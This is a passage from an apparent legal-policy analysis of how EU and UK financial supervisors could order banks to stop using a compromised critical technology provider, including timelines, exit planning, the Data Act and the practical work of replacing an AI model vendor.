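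An order would be much harder to justify before the provider has answered. The supervisor must consider how serious the provider's "non-compliance" is, and a provider that still has 40 days to answer has arguably not failed to comply with anything. The provider might also accept the recommendation the next day, making the order unnecessary.

#### Waiting for the provider's reports

If the supervisor had to wait for the provider's reports under Article 42(8), a provider could cause a long delay by sending none. In the ordinary timetable, the Lead Overseer could request a report on day 150, when the provider refuses. If a daily penalty began 30 days later and ran for its full six months, it would end on about day 362, and the supervisor might still have no report.

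Article 42(6) supports the looser reading, under which the supervisor can decide without the reports, because it mentions the notification to the bank and, if appropriate, the consultation with the cybersecurity authority, but not the reports. In an urgent case, the Lead Overseer could still ask for a report on the day of the refusal, and a one-line answer that the provider had done nothing would remove most of the doubt.

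#### What an "urgent decision" shortens

The guidelines allow the Lead Overseer to shorten or extend the timelines they set if circumstances require it, after consulting the supervisors and recording its reasons. Shortening them could save at most about 28 of the 238 days, because only the two periods of ten working days come from the guidelines. The regulation sets the 30 days for comments and both 60-day periods, so the guidelines cannot change them.

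#### The resulting totals

The totals below assume two days for an urgent assessment by the Lead Overseer and three days for the bank to comment on the order. The three-day figure is comparable to a European Central Bank (2017) rule for operators of important payment systems, who normally get at least 14 days to respond, but typically no more than three business days if serious non-compliance needs immediate action.

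| What happens after the draft | If the supervisor can decide at any time | If 60 days must pass first |
|---|---|---|
| The provider refuses as soon as it receives the recommendation | About 35 days | About 92 days |
| The provider stays silent, and the supervisor notifies the bank in the meantime | About 91 days | About 92 days |
| The provider stays silent, and the supervisor notifies the bank only afterwards | About 95 days | About 152 days |

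The dispute over Article 42(4) therefore matters most when the provider refuses quickly. If the provider stays silent and the supervisor notifies the bank early, the date is almost the same under both readings.

The 35-day case is lawful only on the generous assumption that the bank already knew about the keys or had told the supervisor that it would not act, because the supervisor would notify the bank two days after the recommendation. Giving the bank even two weeks to respond to the risk would bring the total to about seven weeks. The bank would also need time to disconnect after the order, and no emergency rule in Article 42 removes that need.

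### Ordering a bank to correct its own breach

A supervisor may be able to avoid this timetable by acting on the bank's own conduct. Article 50 of DORA lets it require a firm to correct a breach of the regulation, including by stopping a practice temporarily or permanently. This power does not depend on a recommendation, a 60-day period or whether the provider is on the critical list. If a bank sent customers' payment records to the screening company without managing the risk properly, the supervisor could order the bank to stop.

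The supervisor would have to show that the bank broke a rule. A dangerous weakness at the provider does not prove this, because a bank can follow the rules and still have a bad supplier. The supervisor would also have to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, choose a proportionate measure, and give reasons that the bank can challenge on appeal. In some countries the supervisor may have to ask a court to impose the measure, which could take longer than the steps the supervisor was trying to avoid.

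A breach is easier to find after a recommendation, because Article 42(3) requires firms to take into account the risks identified in the recommendation. A bank that ignores those risks breaks DORA, and the supervisor could then either start the 60-day procedure or order a correction under Article 50.

A bank could object that lawmakers wrote a special procedure for leaving critical providers, with a last-resort condition and a list of criteria, and that a supervisor should not avoid it by using another article. The objection is strong if the order requires the bank to leave the provider. It is weaker if the bank must protect its payment records by Friday but can choose how, for example by holding its own encryption keys, removing customer names or pausing the service.

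### General powers over banks

Bank supervisors can also use Directive 2013/36/EU, the EU's main law on bank supervision, which predates DORA. It lets them require a bank to reduce the risk in its activities, products and systems, including outsourced activities. To do so, they need a finding about the bank, for example that it is likely to breach its prudential requirements within 12 months, but not a recommendation to the provider.

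DORA does not appear to have removed these powers, since Article 46 requires authorities to enforce the regulation with the powers in each sector's own law. But the objection about avoiding the special procedure applies here too, and the directive does not cover insurers or fund managers, which have their own laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), the new EBA guidelines of 18 September 2026 replace the 2019 guidelines on outsourcing and cover only services outside information and communication technology, so they do not fill the gap.

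The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks under *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (Council of the European Union, 2013). If it has a supervisory task but lacks the matching power, a framework regulation (European Central Bank, 2014) lets it instruct national authorities to use theirs. This could help if the necessary power existed only in national law, although it would involve another authority in an urgent case.

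### The ECB's urgent procedure and the right to be heard

The ECB must normally let a bank comment before taking a supervisory decision against it. According to Better Regulation's *Article 31 Right to be heard* (2014), the bank can comment in writing on the facts, objections and legal grounds, and the ECB may also offer a meeting. In an Article 42 case, one letter could serve as both the 60-day notification and the invitation to comment, if it described the intended order in enough detail. The hearing would then add no time unless the supervisor wanted to decide within days.

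If urgent action is necessary to prevent significant damage to the financial system, the ECB can adopt a provisional decision first and hear the bank as soon as possible afterwards, under the rule in Better Regulation's *Article 22 Due process for adopting supervisory decisions* (2013). An attack through a service that hundreds of banks share could meet this test, but a weakness that threatened one bank's records probably would not. The ECB would also have to consider whether suddenly disconnecting the service could damage the financial system.

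The exception removes the hearing before the decision, but the ECB still needs a power to make the decision. If it used Article 42, DORA would still require the recommendation and the notification to the bank, and the exception would save about three days in the 35-day case. Combining the exception with the ECB's general powers over banks would save more time and is probably the fastest binding route in EU law for a large bank. The ECB could then issue an order within days if it already had the evidence against the bank.

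### Asking the bank to stop

A supervisor can also telephone a bank and ask it to stop using the service. The supervisor doesn't need a recommendation or a finding of a breach to do this, and the bank could agree the same day. Banks have good reason to take the request seriously, since the supervisor can follow it with a formal measure and will continue to supervise them.

Supervisors can apply this pressure to the whole sector at once. The European authorities issued their statement on frontier AI on 31 July 2026, 24 days after the European Commission published the action plan that prompted it. The statement called for stronger prevention and detection of cyber risks. Mondaq expects financial firms to ask AI providers about the points in it and to continue to impose DORA's requirements through their contracts. The statement is much weaker than a request to stop using a service, but the authorities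 can publish common expectations like these faster than they can complete the 30-day consultation on a single recommendation.

A request is weak because a bank can refuse it, and banks that comply may lose business to competitors that keep using the provider. A bank that thinks the supervisor is wrong has no formal decision to appeal. If a bank's contract requires a minimum payment or several months' notice, the provider can demand the money, and the bank cannot argue that an order forced it to leave.

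## UK directions to the provider and notices to its customers

A UK regulator can order a designated provider to stop part of its service the same day, without first showing that the provider broke a rule. It can ban financial firms from using the provider only if the provider has committed a breach and the regulator has good grounds for thinking that the ban will not harm financial stability. It must also issue a warning notice and a decision notice. Both powers have been in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* since 29 August 2023.

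Suppose the fraud-screening company also serves 40 UK banks and HM Treasury has designated it. As before, a subcontractor abroad holds the only keys to the encrypted payment records and controls them poorly.

### What a direction can require

Under section 312N, the Bank of England, the PRA or the FCA can direct a critical third party to do or refrain from doing something if this appears "necessary or expedient" for one of the regulator's objectives. The Bank's objective here is financial stability. The PRA can rely on any of its objectives, and the FCA on any of its operational ones, which include protecting consumers. The test is easy to meet because "expedient" covers measures that are useful but not necessary.

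A regulator could direct the screening company to take back the keys or to stop sending cardholders' names to the subcontractor. It could also direct the company to keep serving the banks while they move elsewhere and to help them copy their records.

Section 312M lets the regulators make rules for providers, but only about their services to financial firms. Section 312N has no such limit, so read very literally, it would let the Bank direct a cloud company to cut off an airline. But the Bank would struggle to explain how this helped financial stability, and UK cyber or emergency legislation would be a more natural basis for such a direction.

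### When a direction takes effect

A direction can take effect immediately or on a stated date only if the regulator reasonably considers that timing necessary. If the notice specifies neither, the direction takes effect only once the matter is no longer "open to review". Under section 391(8) of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a matter stays open while anyone can still refer it to the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears challenges to financial regulators' decisions, and, if someone does, until the case and any appeal have ended. A provider could therefore delay an undated direction for a long time, so a regulator that needs to act quickly has to specify the timing and justify it.

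The regulator must give written reasons for the direction and its timing, and must invite the provider to comment. The Act sets no minimum period for comments. If the direction takes effect immediately, the provider comments while complying, and the regulator then decides whether to keep, replace or revoke the direction.

The provider can also go to the Tribunal, but this does not automatically suspend a direction that has taken effect. Section 133 of the Act, in *Part IX Hearings and Appeals*, allows the Tribunal's rules to provide for suspension, and a 2011 High Court judgment published by The National Archives describes such a power in the rules. If the Tribunal disagreed with a direction, it would send the matter back to the regulator with its findings, but it could not write a different direction itself.

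### Who pays for the interruption

If the company stopped screening payments as directed, it might break its contracts with the banks. Section 312N protects the company and its staff from having to pay damages for obeying the direction, but only if the regulator gave it to resolve or reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the UK financial system. In the direction, the regulator must state this purpose and tell the provider about the immunity. The immunity does not cover bad faith or a breach of section 6(1) of the Human Rights Act 1998.

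A direction meant only to protect consumers would give the provider no immunity. A provider facing large contractual claims might then challenge the direction, or ask the regulator whether financial stability was also at risk.

The immunity leaves the banks to bear much of the loss. They could probably refuse to pay for screening they did not receive, since the immunity covers only damages. Parliament also excluded the Act's usual right to sue over a breach of regulators' rules, so a bank could not recover its losses from the company that way. A foreign court might take a different view of the immunity if another country's law governed the contract.

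### If the provider ignores the direction

A provider that ignores a direction breaches the Act. The regulator can publish a censure or begin the procedure for a prohibition notice, but it cannot fine the provider. Seven respondents commented on the proposed enforcement policy for critical third parties, and four wanted a power to fine. One doubted that the existing measures would deter large international hosting companies. *The Bank of England's approach to enforcement* (Bank of England, 2024) does not comment on the suggested power to fine because the consultation did not cover the scope of the regulator's powers.

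This is a serious weakness if the provider resists. The regulator might be able to seek an injunction under section 380, the Act's general provision on court orders against breaches. Without an injunction, an emergency direction would depend on the provider's willingness to comply, because a prohibition notice takes much longer.

### What a prohibition notice can do

Section 312R applies once a regulator considers that the provider has breached a requirement of the regime. This threshold is not very high, because some requirements are broad. Under the PRA's *Critical third parties* rules, in force since 1 January 2025, a provider must act prudently, manage its risks effectively and organise its affairs responsibly. The screening company may well have broken these rules by leaving the only keys with a careless subcontractor.

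The Bank of England says only one of the rules, the duty to deal openly and cooperatively with the regulators, applies beyond a provider's systemic services.

A notice can completely ban the provider from supplying firms, or firms from using the provider. It can instead stop only new contracts, or let the service continue under conditions. The terms can vary by service and by firm. A bank that disobeyed the notice would itself breach the Act, so its regulator could take action against it.

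### Warning the provider and the banks

The regulator must first send a warning notice to the provider and any firms the prohibition would relate to, setting out the proposed terms. Under section 387 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, recipients must have at least 14 days to respond. The regulator then has a "reasonable period" to decide whether to send a decision notice.

If the proposed notice barred the 40 banks from using the screening service, each of them would receive a warning. If it barred only the company from supplying them, the regulator could argue that the notice related to the company alone, though that reading seems too narrow because the banks would lose the service either way. However, the Bank does not seem to assume that customers will always receive a warning. When three respondents asked for firms to have advance notice of disciplinary measures, the Bank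 replied that this might be necessary in particular cases, and that a transitional period could make it unnecessary.

A bank that receives a warning notice may not publish details of the notice unless the regulator already has. It could start looking for another screening company but would have to be careful about what it disclosed.

### A challenge delays the prohibition

A prohibition notice cannot take effect while a Tribunal challenge is pending. Section 133A(4), also in *Part IX Hearings and Appeals*, bars a regulator from taking the action described in a decision notice until the time for a challenge has passed or, if there is a challenge, until the case and any appeal are over. The 2011 judgment puts the time limit at 28 days from the decision notice. Section 312S, which sets out the procedure for prohibition notices, has no exception for emergencies.

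The provider and any "aggrieved" firm can bring a challenge, so one of the 40 banks might delay a notice that the company and the other 39 had accepted. The regulator could argue that the delay affects only the part of the notice that concerns that bank, since section 312R allows different terms for different firms. Separate decision notices would strengthen this argument.

The subcontractor might also be able to intervene, because *Part XXVI Notices* applies the Act's third-party rights to these notices. Those rights can help someone whom a notice identifies and criticises. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Upper Tribunal considered in 2023 that the FCA must wait for a third party's case before issuing a final notice, even if the main subject of the decision has not challenged it. The Tribunal said this after finding that it had no jurisdiction over final notices, so the FCA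 could argue the point again.

Financial firms might learn of the prohibition long before it took effect. After issuing a decision notice, the regulator must publish whatever information about the matter it considers appropriate. The FCA may not publish information if it thinks doing so would be unfair to the provider, harm consumers or damage financial stability. Early publication would give banks more time to leave the provider, but it might also start a rush to the few alternative suppliers.

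### The stability condition

Section 312R(4)(b) allows a prohibition notice only if the regulator is satisfied that the notice "will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury designates providers because disruption of their services "could" threaten that stability or confidence, so designation seems at first sight to rule out the notice.

The two tests can both be met because they concern different events. Designation depends on how bad a failure could be, including a sudden failure of all the provider's services together. The regulator controls the scope and timing of a prohibition, and can avoid the features that would make a failure dangerous. For the hypothetical screening company, the assessment might look like this:

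| Possible notice | Likely result under the stability condition |
|---|---|
| All 40 banks must stop within a week | Fails, unless the banks can quickly screen payments in another way |
| No bank may sign a new contract | Passes, since existing customers keep the service |
| The company may no longer store old payment records | Passes, if the banks can first retrieve the records |
| Six small banks with a second supplier must stop within a month | Passes, if the second supplier can handle the extra payments |
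| All 40 banks must leave over 18 months | Passes only if other suppliers have enough capacity |

The notices that pass most easily also do the least about an urgent danger, since existing customers keep using the service.

The condition also covers confidence, which may be harder to judge. The regulator must publish the notice in the way it thinks will best reach the public. Customers who read that regulators have banned their bank's fraud-screening company may worry about their money even if the bank has a good replacement.

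Suppose that continued use of the service would threaten stability, and a sudden stop would also threaten it, but less. A regulator might want to choose the lesser harm. The ordinary wording of section 312R(4)(b) does not allow this, because the notice itself must not threaten stability. The regulator could argue that a notice does not threaten stability if it makes the system safer overall. This argument is reasonable if the interruption would be small, but much weaker if thousands of card payments would fail.

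The Tribunal could test the regulator's assessment and consider evidence the regulator did not have when it made the decision. For example, a bank could show that the proposed replacement had failed a capacity test after the decision notice.

### Whether a direction could avoid the condition

If the Bank wanted all 40 banks to stop using the service immediately, a prohibition notice would probably fail the stability condition. The Bank might instead direct the company to stop supplying them. No court seems to have ruled on whether such a direction would be lawful, so the answer depends on the wording and structure of the Act.

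The wording favours the Bank. A regulator can direct a provider to refrain from doing "anything", and Parliament attached neither the breach requirement nor the stability condition to this power. The immunity from damages also supports the Bank. It covers a provider's "inaction", which would most obviously lead to a claim if the provider stopped a service it had contracted to supply. The powers also differ in purpose, since section 312R is for disciplining a provider for a breach, whereas a direction can prevent harm by a provider that has done nothing wrong.

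However, section 312R specifically covers a ban on supplying financial firms. If a regulator could impose the same ban by direction, it would have little reason to follow section 312R's longer procedure, and Parliament's conditions would protect hardly anyone. Courts are often reluctant to let an authority use a general power to avoid the limits on a specific one. Banks would also lose a safeguard. Only the provider can refer a direction to the Tribunal, so a bank would probably have to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully.

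The case for a direction is strongest if the stop is short and meant to contain an immediate danger. Stopping the screening for three days while engineers replaced the keys would be different from a ban. An indefinite stop after a breach would resemble a prohibition notice, and a court might well treat it as one.

Even if a direction were lawful, the Bank would have to consider the disruption it would cause. The direction must advance the Bank's financial stability objective, and it could hardly do so if it caused more instability than it prevented. Under this test, the Bank could reasonably accept a few days of declined payments if an attack through the screening company could empty thousands of accounts, but that choice would be much harder to defend under section 312R.

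### Consulting the other regulators

Before using any of these powers, a regulator must consult the other two. The Act sets no minimum time for this, so in an emergency a telephone call may be enough. The regulators also have a general duty to coordinate, which applies only if the burden is proportionate to the benefit. The duty to consult has no such exception, so a provider could easily challenge a direction that a regulator issued without contacting the others.

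The regulators consult each other but do not need each other's consent, so the FCA could issue a direction to protect consumers even if the Bank thought it unwise. One respondent to the 2024 consultation asked how the regulators would align their enforcement, since none of them has the final word. The Bank referred to a memorandum of understanding among the three, which the Act requires them to publish and review every year. The memorandum can help them avoid giving contradictory instructions, but it cannot remove a power that Parliament gave to each regulator.

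### The published enforcement policies

Section 312T requires the regulators to publish a policy on censures and prohibition notices, but not on directions. Providers therefore have less guidance on directions, even though a direction is the faster power and could stop their service the same day.

The Bank and the PRA changed their draft policy after five respondents warned that enforcement, and prohibition in particular, could harm firms and their customers. The final policy requires the regulators to consider whether other suppliers are available, and whether a transitional period or conditions would help customers switch. They will also consider how promptly the provider told affected firms about the breach. A contract that divides responsibility for security between provider and customer may be relevant to blame but does not determine it.

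These changes should make a sudden ban less likely. They also help the regulator meet the stability condition, because planning the customers' move gives it better evidence that the notice will do no serious harm.

The FCA's *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument 2024* (2024) allows enforcement if a provider has ignored a direction, contravened a requirement or broken the rules for critical third parties, provided that action is appropriate and proportionate. Senior FCA staff make these decisions under its executive procedures. The Bank and the PRA use decision-making committees and have promised to involve people with expertise in the providers and their services.

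### Providers established abroad

The Act does not require a critical third party to be a UK company or to set up a UK subsidiary. The designated Microsoft and Amazon companies are in Ireland and Luxembourg, and regulators can address directions to both.

Enforcing a direction abroad is harder. A UK regulator cannot fine the provider, but it can censure it, threaten a prohibition notice or seek a court order that a foreign court will respect. The designated provider may also depend on a parent company that runs the systems from another country. The regulators can demand information from other companies in its group, but a direction binds only the designated provider.

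A prohibition notice can bind a provider's customers, which avoids much of the difficulty of enforcing against a provider abroad. If such a provider refused to cooperate, the regulator could bar UK banks from using it and enforce the ban against the banks. The banks would then have to do most of the work, although they have the least control over the fault.

The UK regulators can also ask EU authorities for help. They signed a memorandum of understanding on critical providers with their European counterparts in January 2026, as Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026) reported. This should make it easier to share findings about companies on both the UK and EU lists. But the EU's Lead Overseer can only make recommendations, so it could not enforce a UK direction.

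### A hypothetical case with dates

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 the Bank of England learns that attackers are using the subcontractor's keys, and consults the PRA and the FCA the same day. Suppose also, generously, that it already has enough evidence of a breach to start both procedures on 2 March.

| Date in 2027 | Direction to the company | Prohibition notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The company must immediately stop sending payment records to the subcontractor, and take back the keys by 9 March | The Bank sends warning notices to the company and the 40 banks |
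| 9 March | The company's comments are due | |
| 12 March | The Bank confirms the direction | |
| 16 March | | The 14 days for comments end |
| 18 March | | The Bank sends decision notices |
| 15 April | | The 28 days for a challenge end |
| 16 April | | The Bank publishes the notice, if nobody has challenged it |
| 16 October | | The ban takes effect after a six-month phase-out |

The direction protects new records on the first day, although it cannot recover the ones that attackers have already copied. If the company can't screen payments without the subcontractor, the direction might interrupt the whole service. The Bank would have to find out on 1 March whether this would happen, before deciding that immediate effect was necessary.

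The prohibition notice is published 45 days after the warning notices, and the banks stop using the company's services six months after that. If the company goes to the Tribunal on 15 April, the 16 April publication date no longer applies and the start date of the ban is unknown. The direction remains in force in the meantime unless the Tribunal suspends it.

By then the Bank may no longer need the ban. If the company has taken back the keys and replaced the subcontractor, the Bank would struggle to argue that forcing 40 banks to leave was still proportionate. It could instead publish a censure or attach conditions to the service. If the company has ignored the direction, the Bank can base the notice on a second, clearer breach.

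### How the UK powers compare with Article 42

The law firm Linklaters described the UK enforcement powers as comparable to those under DORA. The comparison fits the prohibition notice fairly well, since the notice, like an Article 42 order, can make a bank stop using its supplier, but a direction has no real equivalent in DORA.

| | UK direction | UK prohibition notice | Article 42 order |
|---|---|---|---|
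| Trigger | The regulator considers it necessary or expedient for one of its objectives | The provider has breached a requirement | The provider has not corrected a risk in a recommendation, and the bank has not dealt with it |
| Addressee | The provider | The provider, its customers or both | Each financial firm |
| Earliest effect | The same day | About 45 days after the warning notices, if nobody challenges | About 35 days after the draft recommendation in the shortest case; about 238 days after the examination in the ordinary one |
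| Effect of a challenge | Stays in force unless the Tribunal suspends it | Waits until the case and any appeal end | Depends on the court's rules |
| Main safeguard | Written reasons, and a Tribunal challenge by the provider | No threat to stability or confidence, and a Tribunal challenge by the provider or firms | Last resort, with time for the firm to leave |

The figures for the prohibition notice and the Article 42 order exclude the time that firms need to leave.

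An Article 42 order usually takes longer to prepare than a prohibition notice, but it could take effect sooner if the notice is contested, because a challenge does not always suspend the order. The order also does not require a breach by the provider, which matters if a service is dangerous for reasons the provider could not have prevented.

Under DORA, continuity of the bank's business is one of several matters the supervisor weighs, so it could order a bank to leave a provider despite some disruption. Section 312R rules out a notice that would threaten the stability of the UK financial system. That condition concerns the system as a whole, so a notice that caused severe trouble for one small bank could still satisfy it, although the regulator would have to act proportionately.

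The FCA and the PRA can also act bank by bank, using their general powers under Part 4A of the Act to impose requirements on the firms they authorise. They can do this whether or not the Treasury has designated the supplier. These powers could be useful if only a few banks were exposed, or if the danger came from a supplier not yet designated.

### Use since July 2026

No direction or prohibition notice has become public since the first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The regulator must publish any prohibition notice, so one is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but it could have given a direction privately because sections 312N and 312O do not require publication.

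The regulators still seem to be setting up the regime. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported on 24 November that they were consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties.

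## Giving firms time to leave: exit plans and substitutes

Even if a supervisor managed to issue an Article 42 order within 35 days, a bank might need many more months to comply. The supervisor has to give the bank time to adjust. How much time the bank needs depends largely on what it did before the order, for example whether it had already found and tested a replacement.

### What an exit plan must contain

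Article 28 of the EU's DORA requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for every ICT service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave a provider without interrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or giving its clients a worse service. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, and test the plan sufficiently. Before signing a contract, it must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace, but it may sign anyway after weighing the costs and benefits.

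The contract must include a transition period in which the provider keeps supplying the service while the firm moves to a substitute. If an order takes effect before that period ends, the firm can no longer use a service that the provider still has to supply.

The contract must also let the firm terminate on certain grounds, including proven weaknesses in the provider's risk management. A supervisor's order is not one of the listed grounds, but the recommendation behind it would usually be evidence of such a weakness. DORA does not require the contract to let the firm stop paying during a suspension, so a firm that had not negotiated this right could pay for months for a service it was not allowed to use.

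Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773, which supplements DORA, requires exit plans to be realistic and to fit the termination dates in the contract. The ECB's non-binding guide on cloud outsourcing (2025) recommends that each plan include the main milestones, the tasks and skills involved, and a rough estimate of time and cost. It also recommends that someone who did not write the plan check that it is feasible. The bank should at least review the plan in depth on paper, walk its staff through the tasks, and periodically test the most critical steps of the migration.

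The ECB wants exit strategies in place before a cloud service goes live. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this goes further than common practice, in which the parties draw up the exit plan during the first few months of the contract and may not agree the cost of exit assistance until shortly before termination. A bank ordered to stop using the provider before that cost was agreed would have to negotiate it with a provider that knew the bank had to leave.

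### Unplanned exits

The UK PRA's supervisory statement on outsourcing, *SS2/21*, distinguishes planned exits from "stressed" ones, such as those that follow a provider's insolvency. Firms must plan for both, but the PRA concentrates on stressed exits. A prohibition notice with a short phase-out would put a bank in much the same position as a provider's insolvency would, except that the provider would still be there to help.

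The PRA lets a firm choose how to leave a provider, and looks at whether the firm can keep its important services within their impact tolerances, the most disruption it has decided it can accept. The firm may bring the work in-house, move it to another supplier or use a temporary measure such as escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software for the customer to use if the supplier fails. Escrow helps much less if a fault in the software led to the order, because the copy has the same fault.

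The ECB notes that a cloud provider can technically cut off any customer at any moment, so that neither the customer nor another provider can resume the service. It recommends that banks prepare for this, keep access to the data they need, and keep backups physically and logically separate from the original systems.

According to the ECB, continuity measures should keep a service running in the short term, and exit plans should do so in the long term. A six-month suspension fits neither well. A bank's backup arrangements may last only a few days, while its exit plan is designed for leaving the provider permanently. The bank would have to decide whether to pay for a full migration when the old service might be available again the next month.

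### An exit step by step

Each of the 300 banks that use the hypothetical screening company first needs an inventory of everything that depends on the service. Card payments obviously do, but a bank's fraud team may also use the company's risk scores to investigate accounts, and its complaints department may look up old decisions in the company's records. Some dependencies involve other suppliers. The ECB's analysis of the registers in which banks list their outsourcing contracts found an average of four subcontractors per contract.

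The bank then needs a substitute. It has to check the new company's security and finances, agree a contract that meets DORA's requirements, and make sure it doesn't rely on the same careless subcontractor. If the exit plan has an up-to-date list of qualified alternatives, as the ECB recommends, the bank can begin with the contract.

Next, the bank copies its data out of the old service and checks that nothing is missing. In this example the subcontractor holds the only encryption keys, so the bank may receive records it cannot read. The bank also has to rebuild the connections to its payment system and its rules for blocking payments. A score of 80 out of 100 from the new company may mean something quite different from an 80 from the old one.

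The bank can then test the new service, first on past payments and then at full load. It would normally then run both services in parallel, so that staff can compare the two sets of decisions before the bank relies on the new service. An order may rule this out, because the bank would still be using the old service. The supervisor could allow a limited comparison, for instance on records without names. Otherwise the bank would have to compare the new service's decisions with saved decisions from the old one.

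The last step is the cut-over, when the new service replaces the old one. A bank can reduce the risk by moving a few customers first and keeping the option of returning to the old system, though an order might remove that option.

### How ready banks are

The outsourcing registers that banks send to the ECB include the banks' ratings of how hard their suppliers would be to replace. More than 100 of the euro area's largest banks reported data for the end of 2023. Contracts they considered difficult or impossible to move to another supplier accounted for 82% of their spending on critical functions outsourced to external companies, up from 80% a year earlier, according to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025). Of that 82%, banks thought 95% would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house.

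The more detailed figures in the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) look less hopeless. Banks rated 73.7% of contracts as difficult to replace and only 8.6% as impossible, down from 12.5%. For about a third of that 8.6%, they also thought they could not bring the work back in-house, which would leave roughly 3% of all contracts with no way out.

These are the banks' own ratings, and "difficult" could mean three months or three years. They cover every kind of outsourcing, and ICT services make up about half of the hard cases. The data predates DORA, so exit plans may have improved since. Still, Article 28 requires firms to be able to leave without disruption, and the ratings suggest that many banks could not have done so at the end of 2023.

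Tuominen (2026), of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reports in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks were behind on renegotiating supplier contracts and on continuity planning more than a year after DORA began to apply. Cloud services had grown from about 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025. The ECB's priorities for 2026–28 included a review of banks' dependence on the cloud, according to the consultancy Management Solutions, but the ECB does not appear to have published the results.

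Tuominen also said that changes to IT systems were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025. Most of these changes probably had nothing to do with leaving a supplier. But leaving a critical supplier is a large IT change, and an order would make a bank do it under time pressure.

### TSB's failed migration

A planned migration can go very badly, as the British bank TSB's did in April 2018. TSB moved its customers from systems run by its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, to a platform built by its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. Sabadell had bought TSB in 2015, so the two banks had almost three years to prepare.

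The data moved successfully, but the new platform began to fail immediately. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December 2018. The FCA and the PRA fined it £48.65 million in 2022. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, criticised the decision to move most customers at once and found that TSB had tested only one of its two new data centres under load.

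TSB replaced its entire banking platform, which is much harder than replacing a screening service. Its migration is also famous because it failed, while successful ones attract little attention, so this case can't show how often migrations go wrong. However, TSB could keep using its old systems until the new ones were ready, and it had postponed the move once. A bank under an order might not be able to do either. A supervisor who sets a short deadline should therefore ask which tests the bank would have to skip to meet it.

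### What the EU Data Act changes

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has required cloud and similar providers to help customers switch. The version adopted in 2023 sets these limits:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notice from the customer | No more than two months |
| Transition to the new provider or to the customer's own systems | 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible |
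| Retrieval of data after the transition | At least 30 days |

A switch should therefore take about three months from the customer's notice, or about nine if the provider justifies the longer transition. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. During the transition, the provider must keep the service running and secure.

These limits bind the provider, which can't insist on a year's notice or make the bank wait indefinitely for its data. They don't oblige the bank to finish leaving within three months, nor do they supply a working replacement. A bank that received an order could stop sending new records on the first day and let the notice period run, although it might have to pay until that period ends.

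Providers may charge customers only the direct cost of switching, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all. Penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early do not count as switching charges, so leaving could still be expensive. The Act's requirements are also weaker for complex services. Providers of basic computing power and storage must take reasonable measures to help the customer reach comparable results on the new service. Providers of other services mainly have to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data. Services built for a single customer are exempt from some duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules further for customised services under older contracts.

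The Act covers customers in the EU, so a UK bank would have to rely on its contract.

### Three kinds of dependency

How long an exit takes depends a great deal on what the bank bought.

| | What the bank can take with it | What it has to replace | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Its own programs and data | Storage, networks, access controls and any of the provider's special tools | The number of programs to move and test |
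| Packaged application | Exported data | The application itself, and every connection to it | Finding a product that does the same work |
| AI model called through an interface | Its instructions, examples and past outputs | The model, and any special training it received | Showing that the new model is good enough |

A bank that rents only basic computing power can often move its programs in standard packages, such as virtual machines and containers. The ECB gives these as examples of portable technology, but cautions that the portability of more complete cloud services depends on the product. The bank may have to rewrite programs that use the provider's own database or security tools. A large bank might have hundreds of programs on one platform, so it would probably move them in groups over many months.

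When a bank stops using a packaged application, the supplier keeps the software. The screening company would return the payment records but not the method it used to score them. Another supplier's product may be just as good but still require the bank to change its procedures.

### Replacing an AI model

Suppose the bank also uses a language model to sort fraud alerts as urgent or routine. It sends each alert over the internet to the model developer's interface, with written instructions (the prompt), and receives an answer. To change developers, the bank may only have to replace an address and an access key and adapt the format of the messages. This could take an afternoon if its software is built to work with several models.

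But the new model may respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose the bank tests both models on 10,000 old alerts, of which 1,000 were urgent. The old model misses 20 of the urgent alerts and the new one misses 60. The bank then has to rewrite the prompt, test again and perhaps have people check more of the alerts. If it adjusts the prompt until the new model does well on those 10,000 alerts, it needs a fresh set to test whether the improvement carries over to other alerts.

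Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the customer's own examples, ties the customer more closely to the developer, who usually keeps the altered model. If the bank kept its examples, it can reuse them to train another model, but it has to repeat the training and the tests. The Data Act might help the bank recover examples and outputs if the Act covers access to a model, which is plausible but unsettled. It probably would not help the bank get the altered model, because the data that providers must let customers export excludes the providers' trade secrets and intellectual property.

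The bank's risk managers may also need to validate the new model before it affects customers. They would check whether it treats groups of customers fairly, whether staff can explain its decisions and how it handles unusual cases. The fraud team will then need some weeks to learn the new model's mistakes. Staff may know, for example, that the old model overstates the risk of foreign hotel bookings, and correct for that without thinking.

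No bank seems to have published how long it took to replace one developer's model with another's. Developers regularly retire old versions of their models, so banks already do some of this work each time, though usually with advance notice and a successor from the same company. A bank that recorded how long each of these changes took would have a much better estimate for its exit plan.

A bank may also use an AI model without a contract with its developer, because another supplier has built the model into its product. The security company UpGuard lists ready-made machine learning models among third-party arrangements under the PRA's statement. If the bank's inventory leaves out models inside other products, the bank could replace the model it uses directly and still depend on the same developer through its customer service software.

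### How preparation shortens an exit

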